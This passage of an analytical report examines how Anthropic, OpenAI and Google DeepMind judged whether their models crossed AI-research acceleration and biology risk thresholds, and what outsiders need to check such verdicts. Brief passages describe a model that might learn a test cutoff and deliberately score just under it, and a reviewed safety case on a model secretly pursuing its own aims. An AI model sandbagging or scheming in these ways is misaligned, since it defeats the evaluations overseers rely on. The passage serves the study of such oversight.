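METR published its own findings on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent more than 11 weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

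Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the main calculation. Anthropic tracks the capability of successive models with AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on benchmark results. METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

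Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies, which would make its progress look too slow.

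METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The range from 1.3 to 3 reflects METR's judgement about all the sources of error, whereas the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers only chance variation within one analysis. Brinsa attributes the conclusion to "most", not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

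The interval extends from below two to above two, so under a fixed statistical rule Anthropic could not rule out a doubling of the pace, and METR could not establish one from these scores alone. If we treat the interval as a rough probability distribution centered on 1.9, the chance that the pace has at least doubled is about 40%.

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, while the threshold is about overall progress, including messier work that benchmarks capture poorly. Their baselines may also differ. METR used the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. If that rate was 10% higher than METR's average, a factor of 1.9 would fall to 1.73. But if AI was already speeding up research during METR's baseline period, the true factor would be higher than 1.9.

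Anthropic did not let METR publish much of the evidence that could have narrowed the uncertainty. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which ones depended on redacted material.

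The public figure of 1.9 is therefore only part of METR's case, and the full case may be stronger. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were still very uncertain. Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

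### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

To meet the threshold, the acceleration must also be plausibly attributable to AI. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

If the pace is 1.9 times the old rate and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). For AI alone to have doubled the pace, the total would have to be 2.25 times the old rate. But if the policy requires only that the total pace has doubled and that AI is the main cause, a total of 2 is enough. Cotra's summary fits this looser reading better. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed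 the threshold already.

Tadepalli thinks AI's share is less than half. A company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments, because ideas are of little use until someone can test them. In Greenblatt's equation, doubling progress through labour alone takes about 3.5 times as much of it. If computing power for research also doubles, twice as much labour is enough, and the computing power accounts for 45% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Removing 45% of the 80% that METR attributes to AI leaves 44%.

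Anthropic's threshold distinguishes automation from faster growth in computing power, so it matters whether the company counts extra spending that AI may have caused by making it worthwhile. METR is confident about training compute, but Tadepalli's point concerns the computing power that researchers use for experiments. If AI accounted for exactly half of the speedup, the total pace would have to triple for AI alone to have doubled it.

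Cotra asks how much more productive Anthropic's researchers would have to be to double the overall pace of progress. Progress comes from both better software and more training compute, so if only software progress speeds up, it must do so by more than a factor of two. Cotra uses a range of two to three. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour would have to increase by a factor of four to nine. Faster progress also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough guess for the present is a factor of ten.

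Anthropic staff informally report a factor of about 12. Cotra finds the match with the calculated figure surprisingly good, but it is weak support for either figure. The calculation could easily have given five or 15, and METR had criticised Anthropic months earlier for relying on this kind of employee report.

### Anthropic's verdict in November

In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the filing a US company makes before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold. On 10 November, it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

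The new verdict is compatible with September's, which concerned acceleration up to that point. A company can believe that its pace has not doubled but soon will. Since July, however, the threshold has included expected progress, so evidence that the pace had not yet doubled was not enough to place Anthropic below it. The company also needed grounds for not expecting a doubling.

Those grounds were already weak in August, when Anthropic thought it plausible that the factor was above two. By November the trend was clearer. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at about 1.7 in the system card for one of its Haiku models, and that adding newer internal models raised this to about 1.9. The internal models made it much harder to argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate, though someone who looked only at public models could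 still argue this.

"Expect" also needs a time limit. Nearly everyone at a leading AI company probably expects AI to double the pace of research at some point, so on the broadest reading every such company has already crossed the threshold. If the rule were worded "expects within six months", Anthropic could publish a probability for that period and later compare it with what happened.

The date matters because Anthropic's policy lists work the company plans to finish by the time its models reach the threshold. This includes ambitious research on security, logs of all critical AI development that AI checks for problems, and internal testers who find more ways around its safeguards than outside bug hunters do. In August, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was not close to completing all of this. Some of the work could take many months, which is a good reason to let expectations trigger the threshold.

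### OpenAI's 41 debugging tasks

OpenAI also defines its lower threshold by a model's effect on the company. Under its 2025 framework, a model is High in AI self-improvement if using it is like giving each OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. In September, OpenAI determined that GPT-6 Astra did not reach this level.

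Part of the evidence was a test of 41 debugging tasks. Astra scored 78.05%, which corresponds to 32 tasks and has a 95% Wilson interval of about 63% to 88%. OpenAI called this score "below our indicative threshold" without giving the threshold's value.

Whether this is a convincing rule-out depends on the missing cutoff. If the cutoff were 80%, a model exactly at the cutoff would score 32 or fewer about 44% of the time, so Astra's result would be almost no evidence that it is below the cutoff. If the cutoff were 90%, a model at the cutoff would score that low only about 2% of the time. The one-sided 95% upper bound on Astra's true success rate is 86.8%, so with a 5% error tolerance and no safety margin, OpenAI could rule out cutoffs of 87% or higher. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a cutoff of 85% when the true rate is 78%, OpenAI would need a little over 200 tasks.

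The test also measures only debugging, which is one part of an engineer's job. A good assistant also has to choose experiments, notice suspicious results and know when to ask for help. A model could be poor at these even if it solved all 41 debugging tasks. It could also fail nine of the tasks and still save every researcher hours each day.

In November, OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at High but not GPT-6.2 Sol, which means it considered only Astra useful enough to count as the mid-career assistant in the definition. The definition applies to each model separately, and Astra is the stronger of the two, so a split verdict makes sense in the same way as Anthropic's decision to treat Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 differently.

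Scores on 41 tasks would be weak evidence for such a distinction, or for an improvement in Astra since September. If a new model solved every task that GPT-6 Astra solved, it would need to solve six more, for a total of 38 out of 41, before the improvement was statistically significant at the 5% level. A model that solved 36 might be much better, but this test couldn't show it. OpenAI can get better evidence by measuring how much work its researchers finish with each model, which is also closer to what the threshold describes.

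### Google's steady trend

Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly accelerated its end-to-end progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the main evidence was that the company's internal index of model capabilities had kept rising at a steady rate, and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, even though AI wrote most of the production code.

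Google has separate capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), for automating AI research and for accelerating it. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, notes that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as "CCL not reached". FutureSearch estimates a roughly 30% chance that Google will report a crossing by late 2027.

The 88% figure is good evidence against full automation but weak evidence against acceleration. If a code change used to take an engineer ten hours and now takes two hours of directing an AI, a person is still involved every time, but the work goes five times as fast. Google's other measure, the trend in its index, bears much more directly on pace.

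Argon scored above that trend. Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment rather than to AI speeding up the research. Mythos had been several months ahead of Anthropic's trend line, and Anthropic had likewise believed that AI did not cause the jump. Each explanation may be right, but a company that finds a separate explanation for every model above its trend line will be slow to notice when the trend has become steeper.

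A change of pace is also hard to see at first. Suppose an index normally rises by one point a month, and individual models land up to two points above or below the trend line. If the pace doubles, a typical new model will be one point above the old line after one month and two points above it after two months, still within the usual scatter. After six months the gap will be six points, well outside the scatter. A steady trend in October is therefore better evidence that the pace did not change in the spring than that it did not change in September.

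Google's public account had shifted somewhat by late November. In an interview reported by The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. His statement could reflect progress since October, or AI could be important to the work without having raised the overall pace, which was the subject of Google's October finding.

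### What a published rule would have predicted

The companies used different kinds of evidence, and a reader with the same figures could not have reached most of the verdicts by applying the published rules.

| Verdict | Main evidence | Predictable from a published rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August: pace not yet doubled | A rate, estimated at just under 2 | Only if the best estimate decides |
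| Anthropic, September: no sustained doubling due to AI | A rate of at least 1.5 | No; a lower bound can't show that the rate is under 2 |
| Anthropic, 10 November: threshold met | An expected rate | Partly; expectations count, but how sure must they be? |
| OpenAI, September: GPT-6 Astra below High | Test scores, including 32 of 41 | Not without the cutoff and a rule for combining tests |
| OpenAI, November: GPT-6.2 Astra High, Sol not | The usefulness of each model to researchers | No; the definition has no numeric test |
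| Google, October: no significant acceleration | A trend in capability | No; "significant" has no number |

Anthropic's threshold came closest to giving a predictable answer, because it is defined as a rate. Adding an error tolerance would have removed much of the remaining unpredictability. In METR's main analysis, the interval runs from 0.79 to 1.47 times the central estimate. If future estimates have errors of the same relative size, Anthropic could rule out a doubling only when its central estimate is below about 1.36, and could establish one only when it is above about 2.5. Any central estimate in between would be inconclusive, including all those from August to November.

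Anthropic would have needed a default for that wide middle range. In August and September it relied on judgement and decided on "not yet". If its default had been precaution, it would have treated the threshold as reached by August, when it acknowledged in a private report that this was plausible. METR's later interval implies a 40% chance that the threshold had been crossed. At that probability, precaution is justified whenever a missed crossing is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. That condition is easy to meet, because a false alarm would mostly mean finishing security and monitoring work that Anthropic already planned.

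The same default would be much more disruptive at OpenAI's Critical threshold, where a sustained fivefold pace could mean a halt to development. If a company's central estimate was fivefold and its errors were as large as METR's, its interval would run from roughly fourfold to more than sevenfold. It might then have to decide whether to stop work on its best model before it could tell whether the pace had reached the threshold.

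## Whether outsiders can check a verdict from what is published

A reader can check a verdict about biological weapons without seeing the test questions and answers, which contain the hazardous material. The verdict follows from counts, cutoffs and a rule, which a developer could publish on one page.

### The smallest useful disclosure

To work out a verdict independently, a reader needs:

- the number of questions in each test, and how many times the model took it
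- the number it answered correctly
- the number it refused, and whether the developer counted those as right, wrong or neither
- the cutoff, and where it came from
- the confidence bound, and the method used to calculate it
- the rule for combining the tests, including any safety margin and what happens when the results are inconclusive
- the date of the tests, and the dates on which the developer fixed the cutoffs and the rule

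The list includes the number of runs because people can easily mistake repeated runs for additional questions. A model that takes a 100-question test ten times gives 1,000 answers. Someone who treats them as answers to 1,000 different questions will calculate an interval of about 3 points either way for a score near 50%, when it should be about 10.

In an invented example, a developer runs three tests on its model on 10 March, once each. Its rule, dated 1 March, is to declare the model below the threshold only if the upper bound on the model's score is under the cutoff on all three tests. Otherwise, it will report that it cannot rule out a crossing. The bound is a one-sided 95% Wilson bound, with refusals counted as correct.

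| | Protocol repair | Virology | Sequence design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 200 | 150 | 120 |
| Correct | 84 | 60 | 30 |
| Refused | 10 | 12 | 3 |
| Cutoff | 55% | 50% | 40% |
| Source of cutoff | 80th percentile of 40 experts | Average of 30 experts | Survey of 12 experts |
| Cutoff fixed on | 1 March | 1 March | 18 March |
| Upper bound | 52.8% | 54.7% | 34.6% |

The virology bound is above its cutoff, so the verdict is "cannot rule out". Anyone can recalculate the three bounds and reach the same verdict.

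Without the full list, a reader could easily get the verdict wrong. If the developer had counted refusals as wrong answers, the virology bound would be 46.7% and the model would be below the threshold. The model would also be below the threshold if the rule required only two of the three tests. In that case the verdict would depend on the sequence-design cutoff, and a reader who had the dates would notice that the developer chose this cutoff eight days after seeing the score.

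These facts let a reader check that the verdict follows from the scores, but not whether the scores are trustworthy. The table would look the same whether the developer spent a month on elicitation or used one careless prompt, and it wouldn't show if the 150 virology questions covered only 30 experiments or if some of the answers had leaked. A reader with every fact on the list would have taken GPT-6 Astra's zero on the protein-binding test, which OpenAI has since retired, as overwhelming evidence that the model had not crossed the threshold.

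The list is also of little use when a verdict doesn't depend on scores. Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 because of weaknesses such as poor strategic judgement, and readers can't recalculate a verdict reached that way. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, which would let readers check more of its verdicts.

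OpenAI disclosed nearly everything in the biology section of its Astra card. It published the length of the High-level tests, scores with refusals counted both ways, and the cutoffs with their sources. It mainly left out the rule for combining the tests and the dates of the cutoffs, which it could have added in two sentences.

### What the STREAM standard asks for

The most detailed reporting standard for these tests comes from McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, who consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria for reporting question-based tests of chemical and biological capability. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum on a criterion and a full point for meeting all of it. These are the criteria closest to the list above:

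| Subject | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a score | Whether it is strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability | The score ranges that would show either, the reasons for them, and whether the developer set them before the test |
| Length | Number of questions used | If the developer shortened the test, its original length and how it chose the questions |
| Safeguards and refusals | Which safeguards were on, and whether testers tried to get past them | How hard they tried, and how far refusals affected the results |
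| Uncertainty | An interval or standard error | The number of runs |
| Conclusion | The verdict and its effect on the developer's decisions | How much each test contributed; a rule such as "three out of five" is enough |
| Falsification | Which results would have changed the verdict | Whether the developer registered this in advance |

McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to disclose how much time their safety teams had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreements about what the results meant.

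STREAM leaves the choice of interval to the developer, and that choice can change how uncertain a result looks. In one of the paper's sample passages, an invented model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. Another passage gives the same model's standard deviation as 8.2 points. Dividing 8.2 by the square root of ten gives a standard error of 2.6, and two standard errors either way produce exactly the published interval. The interval therefore seems to cover only the variation between runs, not the uncertainty from the choice of questions. If the test had 48 questions, as another sample test does, the choice of questions alone would create an uncertainty of about 14 points either way.

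A developer could earn full credit for uncertainty under STREAM with an interval far too narrow to support a rule-out. STREAM's criteria don't include an error tolerance or a safety margin either. It was designed to measure how well a developer reports its tests, so a thorough report on a useless test would score well. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using it to judge whether a model is safe.

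### How real system cards scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available. Two of the three researchers usually scored each test separately, and the group then settled any differences. They also invited the companies to object.

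At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria, in full or in part. Accounts of individual tests met a smaller share. OpenAI's account of ProtocolQA at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's best account met 11 of 23, and Google's best met 5 of 19.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of SecureBio's virology test. Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no intervals. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how it compared with experts. Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's results and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the rest, although the virology comparison favors the model because the experts took a harder version.

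The choice of test format can hide progress between models. In the o3 report, OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which the model picks one answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models on its recommended version, in which a model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. A developer that relied on comparison with an older model could have concluded from the first result that o3 was no better than o1.

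None of the three reports specified what evidence would have led to a different verdict. Anthropic published a cutoff for each test but not how the results would be combined. OpenAI had cutoffs but did not publish them, and Reed and colleagues urged it to do so. By September 2026, OpenAI was publishing cutoffs for all eight biology tests behind Astra's verdicts, so reporting has improved on at least this point since the scoring.

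The missing decision rule seems to be a more persistent problem. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) reviews eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, published up to this spring. Samadi found that the weaker ones gave a polished conclusion without enough of the decision rule or the elicitation conditions behind it. Samadi didn't score the documents against fixed criteria, so this is a critic's judgment, but it matches what Reed and colleagues found.

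Samadi and the STREAM team disagree about whether the facts must all be in the main report. STREAM gives no credit for anything outside it, because readers may miss it. Samadi thinks several documents can work as well as one if readers have a clear route through them. Google, for example, split its case for Gemini 3 Pro across a model card, a longer safety report and a supplement on methods. The number of documents matters little to someone trying to recalculate a verdict, as long as the facts are published and refer to the same version of the model.

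### What a developer has reason to hide

McCaslin and colleagues accept that a report can be hazardous if it contains dangerous information or draws attention to it. Reed and colleagues add that elicitation methods might help attackers or have commercial value, and that published questions can end up in a model's training data. OpenAI, for example, published the overall conclusion of its two pandemic experts but held back their findings, saying in the GPT-6.2 card that they could draw attention to "harmful biological insights" (quoted in Turner).

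That is a good reason to withhold a transcript, but it applies to very few of the facts a reader needs. An attacker would learn nothing useful from the number of questions, the method for the interval, the combining rule or the dates.

Scores need more care. If a card showed that a model got 90% on one stage of an attack and 20% on the next, an attacker would learn which of the model's advice to trust and what kind of specialist to recruit. But a reader can usually recalculate a verdict from each test's total, without a breakdown by topic. If the decision rule works stage by stage, the developer could label the stages A, B and C instead of naming them. Totals could also help someone choose which model to misuse, but developers already publish them, often as advertising.

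Publishing refusal counts could reveal weak defences, but waiting until the weaknesses are fixed avoids most of the danger. SecureBio, for example, published the low refusal rate of the early GPT-6.2 Astra only after OpenAI had fixed the fault.

Hiding exact cutoffs from the public doesn't stop a developer from training a model to the test, because the developer knows its own cutoffs. Fear of such training is why cutoffs are the detail developers might most plausibly want to keep secret. But to push a score down, a developer would need the questions far more than the cutoff. SecureBio withholds the answers to its private tests from AI companies, keeps a further set of tasks that no outsider sees, and compares models' scores on the two sets. It also reports only overall statistics, so that companies can't train on particular tasks. SecureBio therefore treats totals as safe to publish, even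 though it has good reason to worry about training to the test.

A secret cutoff could help if a model might learn the number from its training data and deliberately score just under it. That would justify withholding the cutoff until after the test, and perhaps changing it for later models, but not keeping it secret permanently.

OpenAI published the cutoff for virology troubleshooting but not the one for its debugging test of AI research skills. If it withheld cutoffs for fear of misuse, one would expect the opposite. Commercial secrecy might explain the choice, though a rival would learn little from the debugging cutoff that it couldn't learn from Astra's score, which OpenAI published.

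### What outside reviewers saw

When a developer can't publish something, an outsider can review it privately and report the findings. This can substitute for publication only if the outsider examines the same question the verdict addresses, and most reviewers so far have examined something else.

SecureBio had unusually good access to GPT-6.2 Astra. On 26 October, OpenAI gave it several versions of the model, including one without biological safeguards, so refusals could not hide the model's abilities. OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's full ability, but SecureBio chose its own methods. It sent OpenAI preliminary findings after four days and a final report on 13 November, four days before the release. SecureBio published its own account on 2 December, so customers could not read it for the first two weeks after the release.

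The review is a useful check on scores. In SecureBio's figures, the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored about 58% on the virology test, leaving out refused questions. OpenAI had reported 55.8%, or 63.1% with refusals counted as correct. Without the refusals, OpenAI's figure would be about 60%, so the two organisations' results roughly agree.

SecureBio describes its task as assessing the model's abilities and the effectiveness of its safeguards, which is different from confirming that the model is High and not Critical. To confirm that, it would have needed OpenAI's Critical-level results and cutoffs, and a rule for combining them. A reader can reasonably take "no distinct step change" as support for OpenAI's verdict, since the previous model had the same rating. But if that earlier rating was wrong, the same finding would support giving the new model the same wrong rating.

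A group of reviewers with much less access asked harder questions about the safety case Google DeepMind had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Google argued that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, because that would require both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. Google's tests suggested that the model didn't have both.

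Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months on the review of this argument described in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They worked from public documents and had no access to Google's internal risk analysis, though Google clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft.

The reviewers found that the test results gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model did poorly on the kinds of task Google had designed, but only weak support to the more important claim that it would lack these abilities in real use. They also challenged the assumption that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2024, an ordinary mistake in an update from the security company CrowdStrike, whose software had privileged access, crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and nobody had hidden anything.

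A table of scores would not have revealed that flaw, so published reasoning is useful in a way that the minimum list is not. But Barrett and colleagues still couldn't confirm a determination. They couldn't tell whether Google had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model or had written it only as research. Google also hadn't defined "severe harm" precisely enough for them to test the claim, so they had to supply their own definition.

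They chose not to quantify the strength of the evidence because the estimates would have been highly subjective and many of the tests overlapped. An outside reviewer who tried to turn a holistic verdict into a calculation would probably face the same problems.

### Anthropic's redactions

Anthropic tells readers more than most developers do about how it decides what to redact. In February 2026, in connection with its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, it gave two grounds for redacting text: the text might directly increase the risk of misuse, or it might reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". An internal team and some outside reviewers would see the redacted passages and comment on whether the redactions were justified.

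This protects readers against a company that hides embarrassing facts in the name of security. Withholding text for commercial reasons needs closer scrutiny than withholding it to prevent misuse, because the company is weighing its own interests against the public's. But a reviewer can agree that a passage should stay secret without agreeing with the verdict.

Outside review of Anthropic's reports began with a pilot in which the company asked METR to review a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic had already determined that the model was below the relevant threshold, and its policy did not depend on the report. METR has since had fuller access, which included five redacted passages and answers to more than two dozen questions about the February 2026 risk report, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

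Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could request an external review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so, as Mowshowitz notes. METR examined the section on AI research and disputed its wording, but the verdict on CB-2 received no such review, even though Anthropic had just changed that threshold. The report does include a review by Claude, which also read an incident that Anthropic had redacted, according to The Next Web. Claude therefore had access that outsiders lack, but it is not an independent reviewer because it is Anthropic's own model.

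Confirming a verdict could be a much smaller job than any of these reviews. The developer would give a reviewer its decision rule before the tests and the results afterwards, and the reviewer would publish a statement on whether the verdict follows from them. STREAM already allows something similar. A developer can leave out sensitive details without losing credit if it shows them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and includes that party's statement in its report. With the facts on the minimum list, checking the arithmetic would take an afternoon. The reviewer could spend the rest of the time reading a sample of questions and transcripts to check what the list doesn't show.

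### Registering the rule before the tests

For full credit on falsification, STREAM requires the developer to have registered its interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. In the paper's sample text, an invented developer sends its criteria to the British and American government AI institutes before testing. The developer will raise the model's risk rating if at least three of five conditions hold. The conditions include that the model beats the experts' average on two or more tests, that it improves novices' results by at least 30 percentage points, and that more than half of an expert panel thinks it needs stronger safeguards.

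A rule like this can include expert judgement as well as scores, which should appeal to people who distrust purely statistical rules. Panel members can weigh whatever evidence they like, and the developer commits only to what it will do with their answer.

Registration doesn't have to bind the developer. Reed and colleagues suggest registering an indicative set of results that would signal a higher risk than expected, which the developer could later reinterpret given new information. If it did, readers would see the change and could judge the reasons. Mowshowitz expects that a leading company whose model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. Registration wouldn't prevent that, but it would make it much harder to do without readers noticing.

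A developer that wants to keep its rule secret until it releases the results could first publish a cryptographic hash of the rule, a short code calculated from the text. Once the rule was released, anyone could recalculate the hash and confirm that the text hadn't changed. The developer would have to publish exactly one hash for each model, since otherwise it could publish hashes of several rules and reveal only the rule that gave the verdict it wanted.
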